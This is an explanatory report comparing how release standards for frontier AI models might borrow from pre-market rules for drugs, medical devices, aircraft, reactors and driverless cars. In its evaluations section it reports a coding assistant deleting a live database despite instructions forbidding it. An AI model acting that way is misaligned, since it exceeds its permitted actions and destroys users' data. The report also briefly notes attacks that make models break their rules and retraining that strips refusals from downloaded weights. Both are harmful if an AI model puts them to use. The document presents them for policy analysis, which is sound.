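# Safety Standards for Releasing AI Systems, Compared with Testing Rules for Driverless Cars and Other Safety-Critical Products

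## What a release standard has to decide

A release standard sets out what a maker must show, to whom and with what evidence, before offering a product to the public. Medicines, aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars have had such standards for decades. In artificial intelligence (AI), the debate mostly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Releasing a model means making it available to people outside the company that built it, either as a service the company runs or as a file people can download.

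Americans who want stricter rules for AI often begin by comparing it with older products. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public and should do the same with its most powerful AI models. When the memo came out in August 2026, companies gave their models to government testers only if they chose to. The testers work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has a budget of $15 million, according to Sexton.

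The comparison holds for new medicines and for reactors, which need a licence before they run, but not for cars. Car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) approves none of them, according to its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025). The agency does test some cars, but only once they are on sale. It buys them from dealers and pays laboratories to test them, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a 2013 description of its compliance office.

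Even a single regulator doesn't treat all its products the same way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in its consumer guide *Is It Really 'FDA Approved'?* that it reviews new drugs before sale but does not approve cosmetics or dietary supplements. Companies can sell many supplements without even notifying the agency. Medical devices fall in between, and the riskier ones get more scrutiny. So "vetted before sale" covers several different arrangements, and someone who wants AI models treated like cars may be asking for less vetting than they think.

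### Five questions

Sexton wants an independent evaluation to settle whether a model is safe to release. That sounds like one question, but a rule that answers it has to settle five:

- Which harms count?
- How much risk is acceptable?
- What evidence must the maker produce?
- Who judges the evidence?
- What happens after release?

A standard can be strict on one of these questions and weak on another. Suppose a country's safety standard for toasters counts only electric shock as a harm. A toaster that never shocks anyone but sometimes starts a fire would pass. Suppose the country then adds fires and sets a very strict limit of one fire a year for every ten million toasters, but requires only a test of fifty toasters, each run in a laboratory for the equivalent of a year. A toaster ten thousand times worse than the limit would get through that test without a fire about 95 times out of 100.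 A government inspector wouldn't help much, because the inspector would see the same fifty results. A country with no inspector, where makers certify their own toasters, might do tolerably well if makers had to report every fire and recall the faulty model.

Regulators differ in these ways. On harms, the FDA asks whether a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the intended use. For tobacco, it uses a different standard that considers the whole population, including people who never smoke. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research survey published by the British government, notes that many potential harms from AI systems also fall on third parties, as when someone uses a model to make intimate images of a person without their consent.

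A standard can state acceptable risk as a number. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), US aviation guidance sets the limit for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight hour. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are stated abilities, such as giving real help in making a weapon, that trigger extra safeguards or stop a release. These thresholds describe what a model can do, but don't specify how often harm will follow or how bad it will be. Ziosi and colleagues regard them as a stand-in for risk that often ignores factors outside the model, such as who wants to attack whom.

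Producing evidence and judging it are separate tasks, though people easily confuse them because they imagine a regulator with its own laboratory. For drugs, the manufacturer mostly runs the laboratory, animal and human tests, and FDA staff evaluate the results. A standard can also rely almost entirely on oversight after release. The FDA does not approve dietary supplements before they are sold, but it inspects facilities, monitors reports of adverse events and can step in when a safety concern arises.

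Much of this will be familiar to engineers from ordinary risk management. Ziosi and colleagues describe the usual sequence, in which an organisation sets the scope and criteria, identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe it would be, compares the result with the criteria, and reduces the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the product. This sequence covers harms, limits and evidence. But an organisation can carry out every step itself, so a release standard must also specify who else, if anyone, has to agree to the release.

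### What a company releases

What counts as the product is less obvious for an AI model than for a toaster, and the answer affects what a standard can require.

The core of an AI system is its weights, numbers that represent the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Developers run the network on enormous amounts of data, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights whenever the network gets something wrong. The finished model contains billions or trillions of weights, and researchers often can't trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Nobody can yet inspect a frontier model the way a safety inspector can use a toaster's wiring diagram to see where the heat goes, which is a large part of why the discussion of AI safety relies so heavily on testing.

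A release standard has to specify whether it covers a model or a system. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a *model*, such as GPT-5, from a *system*, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. People rarely use the bare model, and the same model can be fairly safe in one system and much less safe in another.

Much of the difference comes from safeguards, the measures that lower the risk from a capable model. Developers build some into the weights by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or training the model to refuse harmful requests. Outside the model, they filter dangerous inputs and outputs, monitor how people use the service, and check who gets an account. Companies layer these safeguards because no single one is reliable. In one exercise that Bengio and colleagues cite, participants collected more than 60,000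 attacks that made leading models break their developers' rules.

Which safeguards survive depends on how people get access to the model. A company can keep the model to itself, offer it through an app, let other firms' software send it requests, let customers train it further, or publish the weights for download. As long as the company hosts the model, it controls the filters and can close an abuser's account or fix problems for everyone at once. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the company's monitoring and retrain it to undo the refusals. A recall can prevent much of the harm from a badly inspected toaster, but it isn't really available for published weights, because hosting sites can delete only their own copies, not the ones people have downloaded.

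### Use inside the company

Unlike a toaster in a warehouse, an AI model could cause harm before its release, because its developer may already be using it for a great deal of work. The use of a model inside the company that built it, often before release, is called internal deployment.

Researchers define internal deployment differently. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, limit the term to systems available only within the organisation that develops them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this excludes models a company also offers to outsiders. They include any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure. The wider definition seems more useful for a release standard, because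 a model's work on its successor can still cause harm after customers get access to the model.

The model used inside a company may also differ from the one it sells. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which developers build to comply with any request and use for research. Employees can sometimes rewrite a model's standing instructions. They can also give it access to private code and the ability to start training runs, neither of which a customer's chatbot would have. Internal use can be extensive. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, disclosed that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development" and that staff who worked with a preview version saw their productivity rise fourfold on average.

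Outsiders can learn about a released model from user reports, press coverage and independent research, but they learn about an internal model only what the company chooses to disclose. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies must send the FDA their trial protocols before testing starts. A standard that takes effect only at release would miss the period of internal use before it, which may well include the model's most sensitive work.

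### Evaluations and the system card

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The most common type is the benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for inputs that make the model behave badly. An uplift study compares how well people carry out a task with the model's help and without it, for instance with only a web search. This comes closer to showing whether the model would help someone with bad intentions.

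These tests don't yet amount to certification as engineers use the term. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe how certification in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry requires a system to behave consistently, degrade predictably under stress and keep the severity of its failures within bounds. Tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) usually report only an average success rate. Two agents that each complete nine tasks in ten get the same score, even if one gets date formats wrong and the other occasionally deletes a customer's database. In one real case, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

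Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models through two benchmarks and measured reliability (consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures) separately from accuracy. Over two years of model releases, accuracy had risen markedly but reliability had improved only a little. Newer models may be more reliable, but an average accuracy score wouldn't show it.

Companies publish their evaluation results in a system card, sometimes called a model card, which comes out with the model and also describes its training and limitations. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies also use the card to report on internal deployment, by describing what the models do inside the company, how long they work without a human steering them, and which safeguards apply.

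In terms of the five questions, a system card supplies useful evidence but no independent judge. For most outsiders it is the main source of evidence about a new model, but the company that writes it has normally also chosen the harms to test for, set the threshold and decided that the results were good enough. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

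### How a general-purpose model differs from a drug or a car

Three features of general-purpose models make it hard to borrow a release standard from an older product:

- They have no fixed use. The FDA approves a drug for an intended use, and a car maker knows that its product will carry people along roads. People use one and the same model to write software, ask about symptoms and draft contracts, and no tester can list in advance everything they will try.
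- Some people set out to misuse them. Part of the public actively looks for ways around the safeguards, and shares the ones that work.
- They change often. Sexton notes that frontier models ship "on a timescale of months", and developers go on altering a model, its filters and its tools after release.

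## Approval and self-certification for drugs, devices, aircraft, reactors and cars

New drugs face one of the most demanding release standards in the United States. A developer must satisfy the FDA twice, before giving the drug to people and again before selling it. The trials in between take years, and most drugs fail them.

### How drugs came to need approval

None of this existed in June 1937, when a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that worked well against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, normally used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous, and the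 company sent out 633 shipments. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats.

Massengill could legally sell the medicine because the drug law of 1906 required no safety studies. The FDA could seize it only because the label said "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no authority to recover it. A few simple animal tests or a look through the medical journals would have revealed the danger.

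The next year, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. But under the law, an application was approved automatically if the FDA did not act on it within a set time, according to *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006).

Approval by default made it harder to keep thalidomide off the American market. The German firm Chemie Grünenthal sold the drug as a sleeping pill, and it caused malformations in thousands of babies in Western Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the American application from 1960, thought the evidence of safety was too weak. The application would have been approved automatically if the FDA had not responded within 60 days, so she repeatedly returned it as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Meanwhile, the company seeking approval had given tablets to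 more than a thousand doctors as experimental samples, which the law barely controlled.

The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 ended automatic approval, so companies had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug. They also set rules for experiments on people, including informed consent. Companies also had to prove that a drug worked, using well-controlled studies, a change that Meadows's interviewees describe as revolutionary but that had little to do with thalidomide. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings for years on drug prices and on the poor science behind claims of effectiveness, and thalidomide gave Congress an occasion to act. Something similar had happened in 1938, when the sulfanilamide deaths revived a bill that had been stuck since 1933. Much of each law's content was older than the disaster that determined when it passed.

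### Clinical trials

A developer today starts with laboratory and animal tests, then sends the FDA an investigational new drug application containing the animal results, manufacturing details and the plan for the first human study. According to FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, a review team has 30 days to review the application and can impose a "clinical hold" if, for instance, the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. Holds are rare. Under FDA regulations, the trial can begin after 30 days if the agency has not objected and an ethics board has approved it. Before 1962, drugs could go on sale by the same default, but here it applies to a trial with a few dozen closely monitored volunteers.

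Human trials then usually go through three phases. The figures below are the FDA's.

| Phase | People | Length | What researchers look for | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Tolerable dose, acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Signs of benefit, more side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug works, less common side effects | 25 to 30% |

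Multiplied together, these shares imply that 6 or 7 in every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. All of these drugs had looked promising enough in the laboratory for someone to pay for a human trial. CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020* reports industry data in the same range, with a 5.7% chance of approval for conventional small-molecule drugs and 9.1% for biologics, which come from living cells.

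If a drug gets through clinical trials, its developer returns to the FDA with a new drug application. In its guide, the agency tells developers to have adequate data from two large controlled trials before they apply, although since 1997 the law has also let it accept one trial backed by other confirming evidence. For some serious diseases, the agency grants accelerated approval based on an early sign such as a shrinking tumour, on condition that the company later verifies the benefit.

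The FDA's review is a small part of the wait for a new drug. Meadows gives the agency's target for a standard application as ten months. Clinical development took a median of ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). The US health department, HHS, quotes an older average of about eight years in trials, after two and a half years of laboratory and animal work. A faster regulator could therefore save months, but saving years would mean asking for less evidence or finding a quicker way to produce it. Slow approval harms patients who go without a good drug in the meantime, which matters in the argument over whether AI models should need approval too.

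### Medical devices

The FDA also regulates medical devices, from bedpans to heart valves. Congress gave it authority over them in 1976 and created three risk classes. Most Class I devices, the simplest, need no review before sale. Class III devices sustain life or could do serious harm, and they generally need premarket approval. The maker submits laboratory and clinical studies, and the agency must find "sufficient valid scientific evidence" that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, according to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*. The agency aims to decide within 180 days, or 320 if it consults an outside panel, an FDA presentation shows.

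Most of the devices that the FDA reviews take an easier route, called 510(k) after a section of the law. The maker compares its device with one already legally on the market, the "predicate", and argues that the two are substantially equivalent. FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* defines the term. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and it must also meet one of these conditions:

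- it has the same technological characteristics as the predicate; or
- its technology differs, but the difference raises no new kind of question about safety and effectiveness, and the maker's data show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

The FDA usually decides on a 510(k) submission within 90 days, normally without inspecting the factory first. The maker may not sell the device until it has the agency's letter, so 510(k) is still a form of approval before sale, but a much weaker one, because the maker needs to show only that its device is about as good as another. That device may itself have been cleared by comparison with a third, and so on back to devices that were on sale before the 1976 law, whose makers never had to prove them safe or effective.

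Generic drugs also reach the market by comparison, but the comparison is much stricter. As Meadows explains, a generic's maker can skip the original clinical trials only if it shows that the same amount of the same active ingredient enters the bloodstream over the same time. A 510(k) device can use entirely different technology from its predicate.

### How AI reaches the clinic

AI has been going through this system for three decades, mostly as software that reads medical images. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025, of which 1,376 (96%) went through 510(k). The total had grown to 1,614 by September 2026, with the same 510(k) share, according to a tally by the software firm IntuitionLabs.

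The predicates are often not AI. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, a law review article, examines WRDensity, a program that assesses breast density in mammograms and that the FDA cleared in 2020. Kim traces its predicates back through devices without AI to 1991, where the FDA's records of them stop. Kim also points out that the risk classes depend mainly on what a device is for and very little on how it works. Snoring-analysis software and software that helps doctors assess the first hours of a stroke are both Class II, and only 16 of the 1,247 AI devices in Kim's count were Class III.

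The FDA reviews performance data in 510(k) submissions, which for software can include validation studies, so Kim goes too far in describing the route as having "no requirements for testing, clinical or otherwise". A draft guidance document, FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions*, describes cases where the agency may also want clinical data, such as when bench tests can't establish whether two devices are equivalent. The route doesn't generally require a prospective trial, in which researchers use the device on new patients and see what happens, let alone evidence that patients end up healthier.

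Few makers volunteer that evidence. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for registered trials linked to every AI device on the FDA's list. They found trials for 34 devices, and only three of those trials used a patient outcome, such as death or serious illness, as their main measure. Many of the other devices had been tested in some way, despite what the title suggests. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that about half the devices had some clinical performance study at the time of authorisation, though most of these studies were retrospective, with researchers running the software on old records. A quarter were explicitly reported as having no clinical study.

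Testing a machine-learning system on old records can make it look better than it is. Kim cites a 2022 review of 86 radiology algorithms, 70 of which did worse on data from outside the set their developers had used. The drop was small in about half the cases but exceeded 20% in a few. Recall data suggest a similar problem. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43% of recalls of AI devices came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. They also found that devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

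Substantial equivalence would be an easy standard to adopt for frontier models, since almost every new model resembles one already on sale. Experience with medical AI suggests that nearly every new model would qualify, and that the evidence for the first model in the chain would have to support all the others.

### Aircraft

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new kind of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must issue a type certificate for the design. This type approval covers every aircraft the maker builds to that design. The FAA also certifies that the factory can reproduce the design, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate. The FAA estimates that certification typically takes five to nine years for a new type and three to five years for a new version of an existing type.

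The manufacturer and the FAA first agree which rules apply. The manufacturer then writes plans for showing that the aircraft meets each rule, by calculation, ground test or test flight, and carries them out. For decades the FAA has delegated much of the checking of results to the manufacturer's own staff. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work at the time of the 737 MAX. Boeing selected and paid them, but they acted for the FAA when they approved documents.

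There are practical reasons for this odd arrangement. The people who best understand a new flight-control system usually work for the company that designed it, and a government agency would struggle to hire enough of them. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that doing all the work in-house would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Airline travel had also become extremely safe under delegation.

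### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as a new version of the 737, whose original design the FAA had approved in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

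The early version of MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed signals from two kinds of sensor and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, late in development, Boeing extended it to low speeds. The new version could repeatedly move the tail by 2.5 degrees and relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could force down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

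The FAA had delegated approval of the MCAS safety assessment to Boeing staff. The Transportation Department's inspector general later concluded that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modest change to an existing system, and groups within the FAA had not shared what they knew with each other.

In September 2020, investigators for the House Transportation Committee reported that Boeing had not told the FAA about several problems. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the simulator result, but none reported it to the agency. Boeing also learned in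 2017 that a warning light for disagreement between the two angle sensors didn't work on most MAX aircraft, but told the FAA only after the first crash.

Pilots didn't know about MCAS either. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual. The agency, which believed MCAS operated only in rare high-speed conditions, agreed. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to make the MAX seem like earlier 737s. Airlines wanted to avoid simulator training for their pilots, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. A jury later acquitted one of them, the only individual prosecutors charged.

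The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. FAA analysts then estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the FAA kept it on the ground for 20 months.

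Congress changed the rules in December 2020 but kept delegation. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act:

- The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects to act on its behalf.
- A manager who interferes with these employees' work can face a civil penalty.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can change the flight path without the pilot's input.
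- The FAA may not delegate findings about critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

The ban on interference responded to undue pressure on delegated employees. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that House investigators obtained, 39% of the delegated employees who replied said they had perceived such pressure.

The FAA reviewed MCAS at first, and the version it understood best was fairly harmless. It lost track of the system when the design changed late and nobody was required to bring the change to the right people's attention. The FAA is often criticized for letting Boeing assess its own work, which is fair but leaves out this history. A regulator that did more of its own testing could have made the same mistake if it had tested the earlier version.

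### Nuclear reactors

A nuclear plant in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it can operate. Under the older procedure, the company gets a permit to build the plant and a separate licence to run it. Under a newer procedure, it can apply for both together and use a reactor design that the NRC has already certified, much as an airline buys a certified aircraft type.

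An applicant for a reactor licence writes a safety analysis showing how the plant would survive each of a defined set of accidents, such as a broken pipe that drains the coolant. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) check the analysis and sometimes run their own calculations, and an independent committee of experts reviews the staff's work. For the two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the company applied in March 2008 and got its licence in February 2012. It could not load fuel until it had shown that the reactors were built as the licence required. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

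Reactor licensing is the closest precedent for a rule covering AI models during internal deployment, because a company needs permission to start operating a reactor whether or not it ever sells anything to the public.

### Cars in the United States and Europe

American car makers certify their own vehicles against safety standards that NHTSA writes, each with a test procedure. One brake standard requires a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour to stop within 70 metres. The maker attaches a label to each car stating that it meets all the standards in force, and puts it on sale. The maker can rely on simulation or engineering judgement instead of running the government's test, but it breaks the law if it certifies a car when, with reasonable care, it would have known that the certificate was false.

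Self-certification works better for cars than it might seem to, because the standards are measurable. Anyone with a test track can find out whether a car stops in 70 metres, so a maker that cheats risks exposure and a recall. But if no standard covers a new feature, a maker can sell it without approval, and the agency can act only if the feature turns out to be defective. Automated driving has made this gap in the standards much more important.

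In Europe a car needs type approval before sale. The maker applies to an authority in a European Union country of its choice and pays an approved laboratory to test one or more representative vehicles or witness the maker's own tests. Once the authority has approved the type, the maker issues a certificate with every car it builds to that design and can sell the car throughout the Union.

Approval before sale did not prevent Volkswagen's emissions fraud. In 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million diesel cars worldwide contained software that detected emissions tests, from signs such as steering-wheel movement, and turned up the pollution controls during them. European authorities and the American environmental regulator had both approved the cars. The United States requires a government certificate for a car's exhaust emissions, though not for its brakes. The fraud came to light after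 researchers measured the exhaust of cars on ordinary roads. A later European law allowed the European Commission to test cars already on the market and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

### The regimes compared

The table runs roughly from the strictest regime to the loosest, though a reactor and a pill are hard to rank against each other.

| Product | Who tests | Who decides before sale or use | If the regulator stays silent |
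|---|---|---|---|
| New drug, sale (US) | Developer, in human trials | FDA | No sale |
| New drug, start of human trials (US) | Developer, in laboratory and animal tests | FDA and an ethics board | The trial can start after 30 days if the ethics board agrees |
| Nuclear reactor (US) | Applicant; the NRC checks the analysis | NRC | No operation |
| High-risk medical device (US) | Maker, usually with clinical studies | FDA | No sale |
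| New aircraft type (US) | Maker; the FAA joins some tests | FAA, partly through the maker's own staff | No certificate, so no passengers |
| 510(k) medical device (US) | Maker, by comparison with an older device | FDA | No sale |
| Car (EU) | Approved laboratory, or the maker with the laboratory watching | A national authority | No sale |
| Car safety (US) | Maker, by any reasonable method | Maker | The sale goes ahead, as it normally does |

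In almost every row, the maker produces most of the evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, lists this burden of proof among the features that help the agency's system reduce risk. The regimes differ much more in who can block a product and in whether it can go ahead if no one makes a decision.

### What the regimes assume about the product

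All of these regimes assume a fairly fixed design. A drug trial result from 2020 is useful in 2026 because the pill still contains the same molecule. When a design changes, someone has to judge whether the old evidence still applies. For a 510(k) device, the maker makes that judgment first. Small changes usually have small effects in most physical products, but they can have large effects in neural networks. Kim describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly retrained the language model BERT, each time starting with different random values only in its final layer. The accuracy of the resulting models varied by tens of percentage points.

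They also assume a stated use, which a general-purpose model lacks. The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks this limits how far AI regulation can copy the FDA, which mostly assesses safety in narrow contexts. Doctors sometimes prescribe a drug for an unapproved use, but the drug's trials will at least have found a safe range of doses.

Finally, most of these rules assume that engineers know how the product can fail. Reactor designers work through a list of accidents, and brake tests exist because the dangers of bad brakes are well known. A failure that isn't on the list can go undetected. When thalidomide was sold as a sleeping pill, doctors feared fatal overdoses from such drugs, and it seemed unusually safe because an overdose rarely killed anyone.

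Clinical trials depend less on this last assumption than the other methods do. Researchers give the drug to some people and not to others, and count whatever goes wrong, including things nobody predicted. They don't need to understand how the drug works, which is one reason Kim suggests regulating medical AI as a drug. The idea seems sound for a program that looks for strokes, since a hospital can use it for some patients and compare the results. It is harder to apply to a frontier model, because researchers would first have to choose which of its thousands of uses to test, and the model would be out of use before a trial as long as a drug's was finished.

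## How driverless cars get permission to operate

A driverless taxi is probably the regulated product most like an AI model. Its software learned much of its behaviour from data, its developer keeps changing it, nobody can list every situation it will meet, and it can kill people. California passed its first law on driverless cars in 2012, and regulators there and elsewhere have been working out how to judge software drivers since then.

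An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does the whole task of driving without a human ready to take over. Legal definitions are slightly wider. They usually follow a scale from the engineering body SAE International, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5, and include systems from Level 3 up. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when alerted. Robotaxis are at Level 4 and need nobody in the driver's seat. Level 5 cars, which could drive themselves anywhere, don't exist yet.

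At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road at all times. Most rules on automated driving don't cover these cars, so a manufacturer can avoid the rules by keeping a human formally in charge. Michael Brooks, who runs the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, calls this the "Level 2 loophole". In testimony to Congress, Brooks (2026) said Level 2 cars had been involved in significantly more deaths and injuries over the past decade than Levels 3, 4 and 5 combined. There are also far more Level 2 cars on the road, so the comparison doesn't show which levels are safer per mile.

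Every automated driving system has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers designed it to work. When Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, its cars could take paying passengers only on certain streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour, and not in heavy rain, heavy fog or snow. If heavy fog set in during a trip, the software had to detect it and bring the car to a stable stop that made a crash less likely, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition".

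Such limits help only if the car can detect when it has reached them. In 2026 Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

### Federal rules

The United States has no federal standard for how well an ADS must drive. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) explains that researchers and companies haven't agreed on how to measure driving performance. NHTSA's standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and mostly assume a human driver. A company that installs its software in an ordinary car can therefore meet every federal standard without showing the agency that the software can drive.

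A car without a brake pedal breaks a standard and needs an exemption. The maker has to show that the car is as safe as one that complies, and that an exemption would serve the public interest. Each exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year for two or three years, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. Oddly, this means NHTSA looks closely at a driverless car with an unusual interior, even though the same software in a car with pedals and mirrors may need no federal review.

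NHTSA has begun to grant these exemptions in stages. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that fixed conditions suit automated driving badly, because a service may start small and slow in one district and later grow into something quite different. The agency now attaches an operating authorisation to the exemption and can widen or tighten that authorisation as the technology changes. But it is rewriting its equipment standards, including the one that requires a brake pedal, so that driverless cars can comply. Once it finishes, fewer manufacturers will need an exemption, and NHTSA will lose one of its few chances to examine an automated driving system before it goes into service.

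Most federal oversight of the driving itself comes after a crash. Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Before that, NHTSA learned of them from the news, local police or companies that chose to report them. In 2025, the agency stopped requiring reports of kinds of crash that had seldom led to follow-up. It can also open investigations and order recalls.

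NHTSA may set a driving standard later. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg in July 2026 that the agency wanted to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them, before President Trump's term ends. He wants manufacturers to be able to know "with certainty" whether their vehicles pass.

### California's permits

States decide who may drive on their roads, and California uses that power to license driverless cars in steps. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a stricter version of its rules in April 2026. The table shows the steps for a car. Heavy trucks need ten times the test mileage.

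| Permit | Agency | What it allows | What the company needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Tests on public roads with a person in the driver's seat | A safety case and proof that it can pay damages |
| Testing without a driver | DMV | Tests with the driver's seat empty | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver, and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters |
| Deployment | DMV | Commercial use | 50,000 miles of testing without a driver, and a finding by the DMV on safety |
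| Passenger service | California Public Utilities Commission | Robotaxi rides | The matching DMV permit |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety case to cover, among other things, how the company tests for situations it didn't foresee, how long a remote assistant's instructions take to reach the car, and what the company does after an incident.

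To move from testing to deployment, a company must also declare its operational design domain. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, it must certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside that domain, and list the conditions they can't handle reliably, such as snow, black ice or construction zones. It must tell local authorities which roads the cars will use and at what times. To change these limits later, it needs the DMV's permission again, which for a car requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more miles of testing.

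The mileage requirements are modest. Human drivers in the United States have fatal crashes so rarely that 100,000 miles of testing can't show whether a driverless car has them more or less often, though it may well reveal a car that drives badly. The DMV therefore has to rely on the safety case, which it can ask outside experts to help assess. Before it grants a deployment permit, it must be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The rules never define the phrase, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out, so the officials who read the application also decide how much risk is acceptable.

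The utilities commission, which regulates taxi-like services, has its own series of permits. Under rules it adopted in 2020, a company starts with free pilot rides and needs a further permit before it can charge fares. The DMV likewise allows members of the public to ride in a test car only if nobody pays.

Instead of revoking a company's permit after deployment, the DMV can limit the size of the company's fleet or restrict where, how fast and in what weather the cars drive, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Police can send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Emergency officials can order all driverless cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave.

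### The Cruise collision

Cruise had completed all these steps, in their older, looser form, by the summer of 2023. On 10 August the utilities commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city objected, partly because its fire department had recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in the way of its crews. A week after the decision, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

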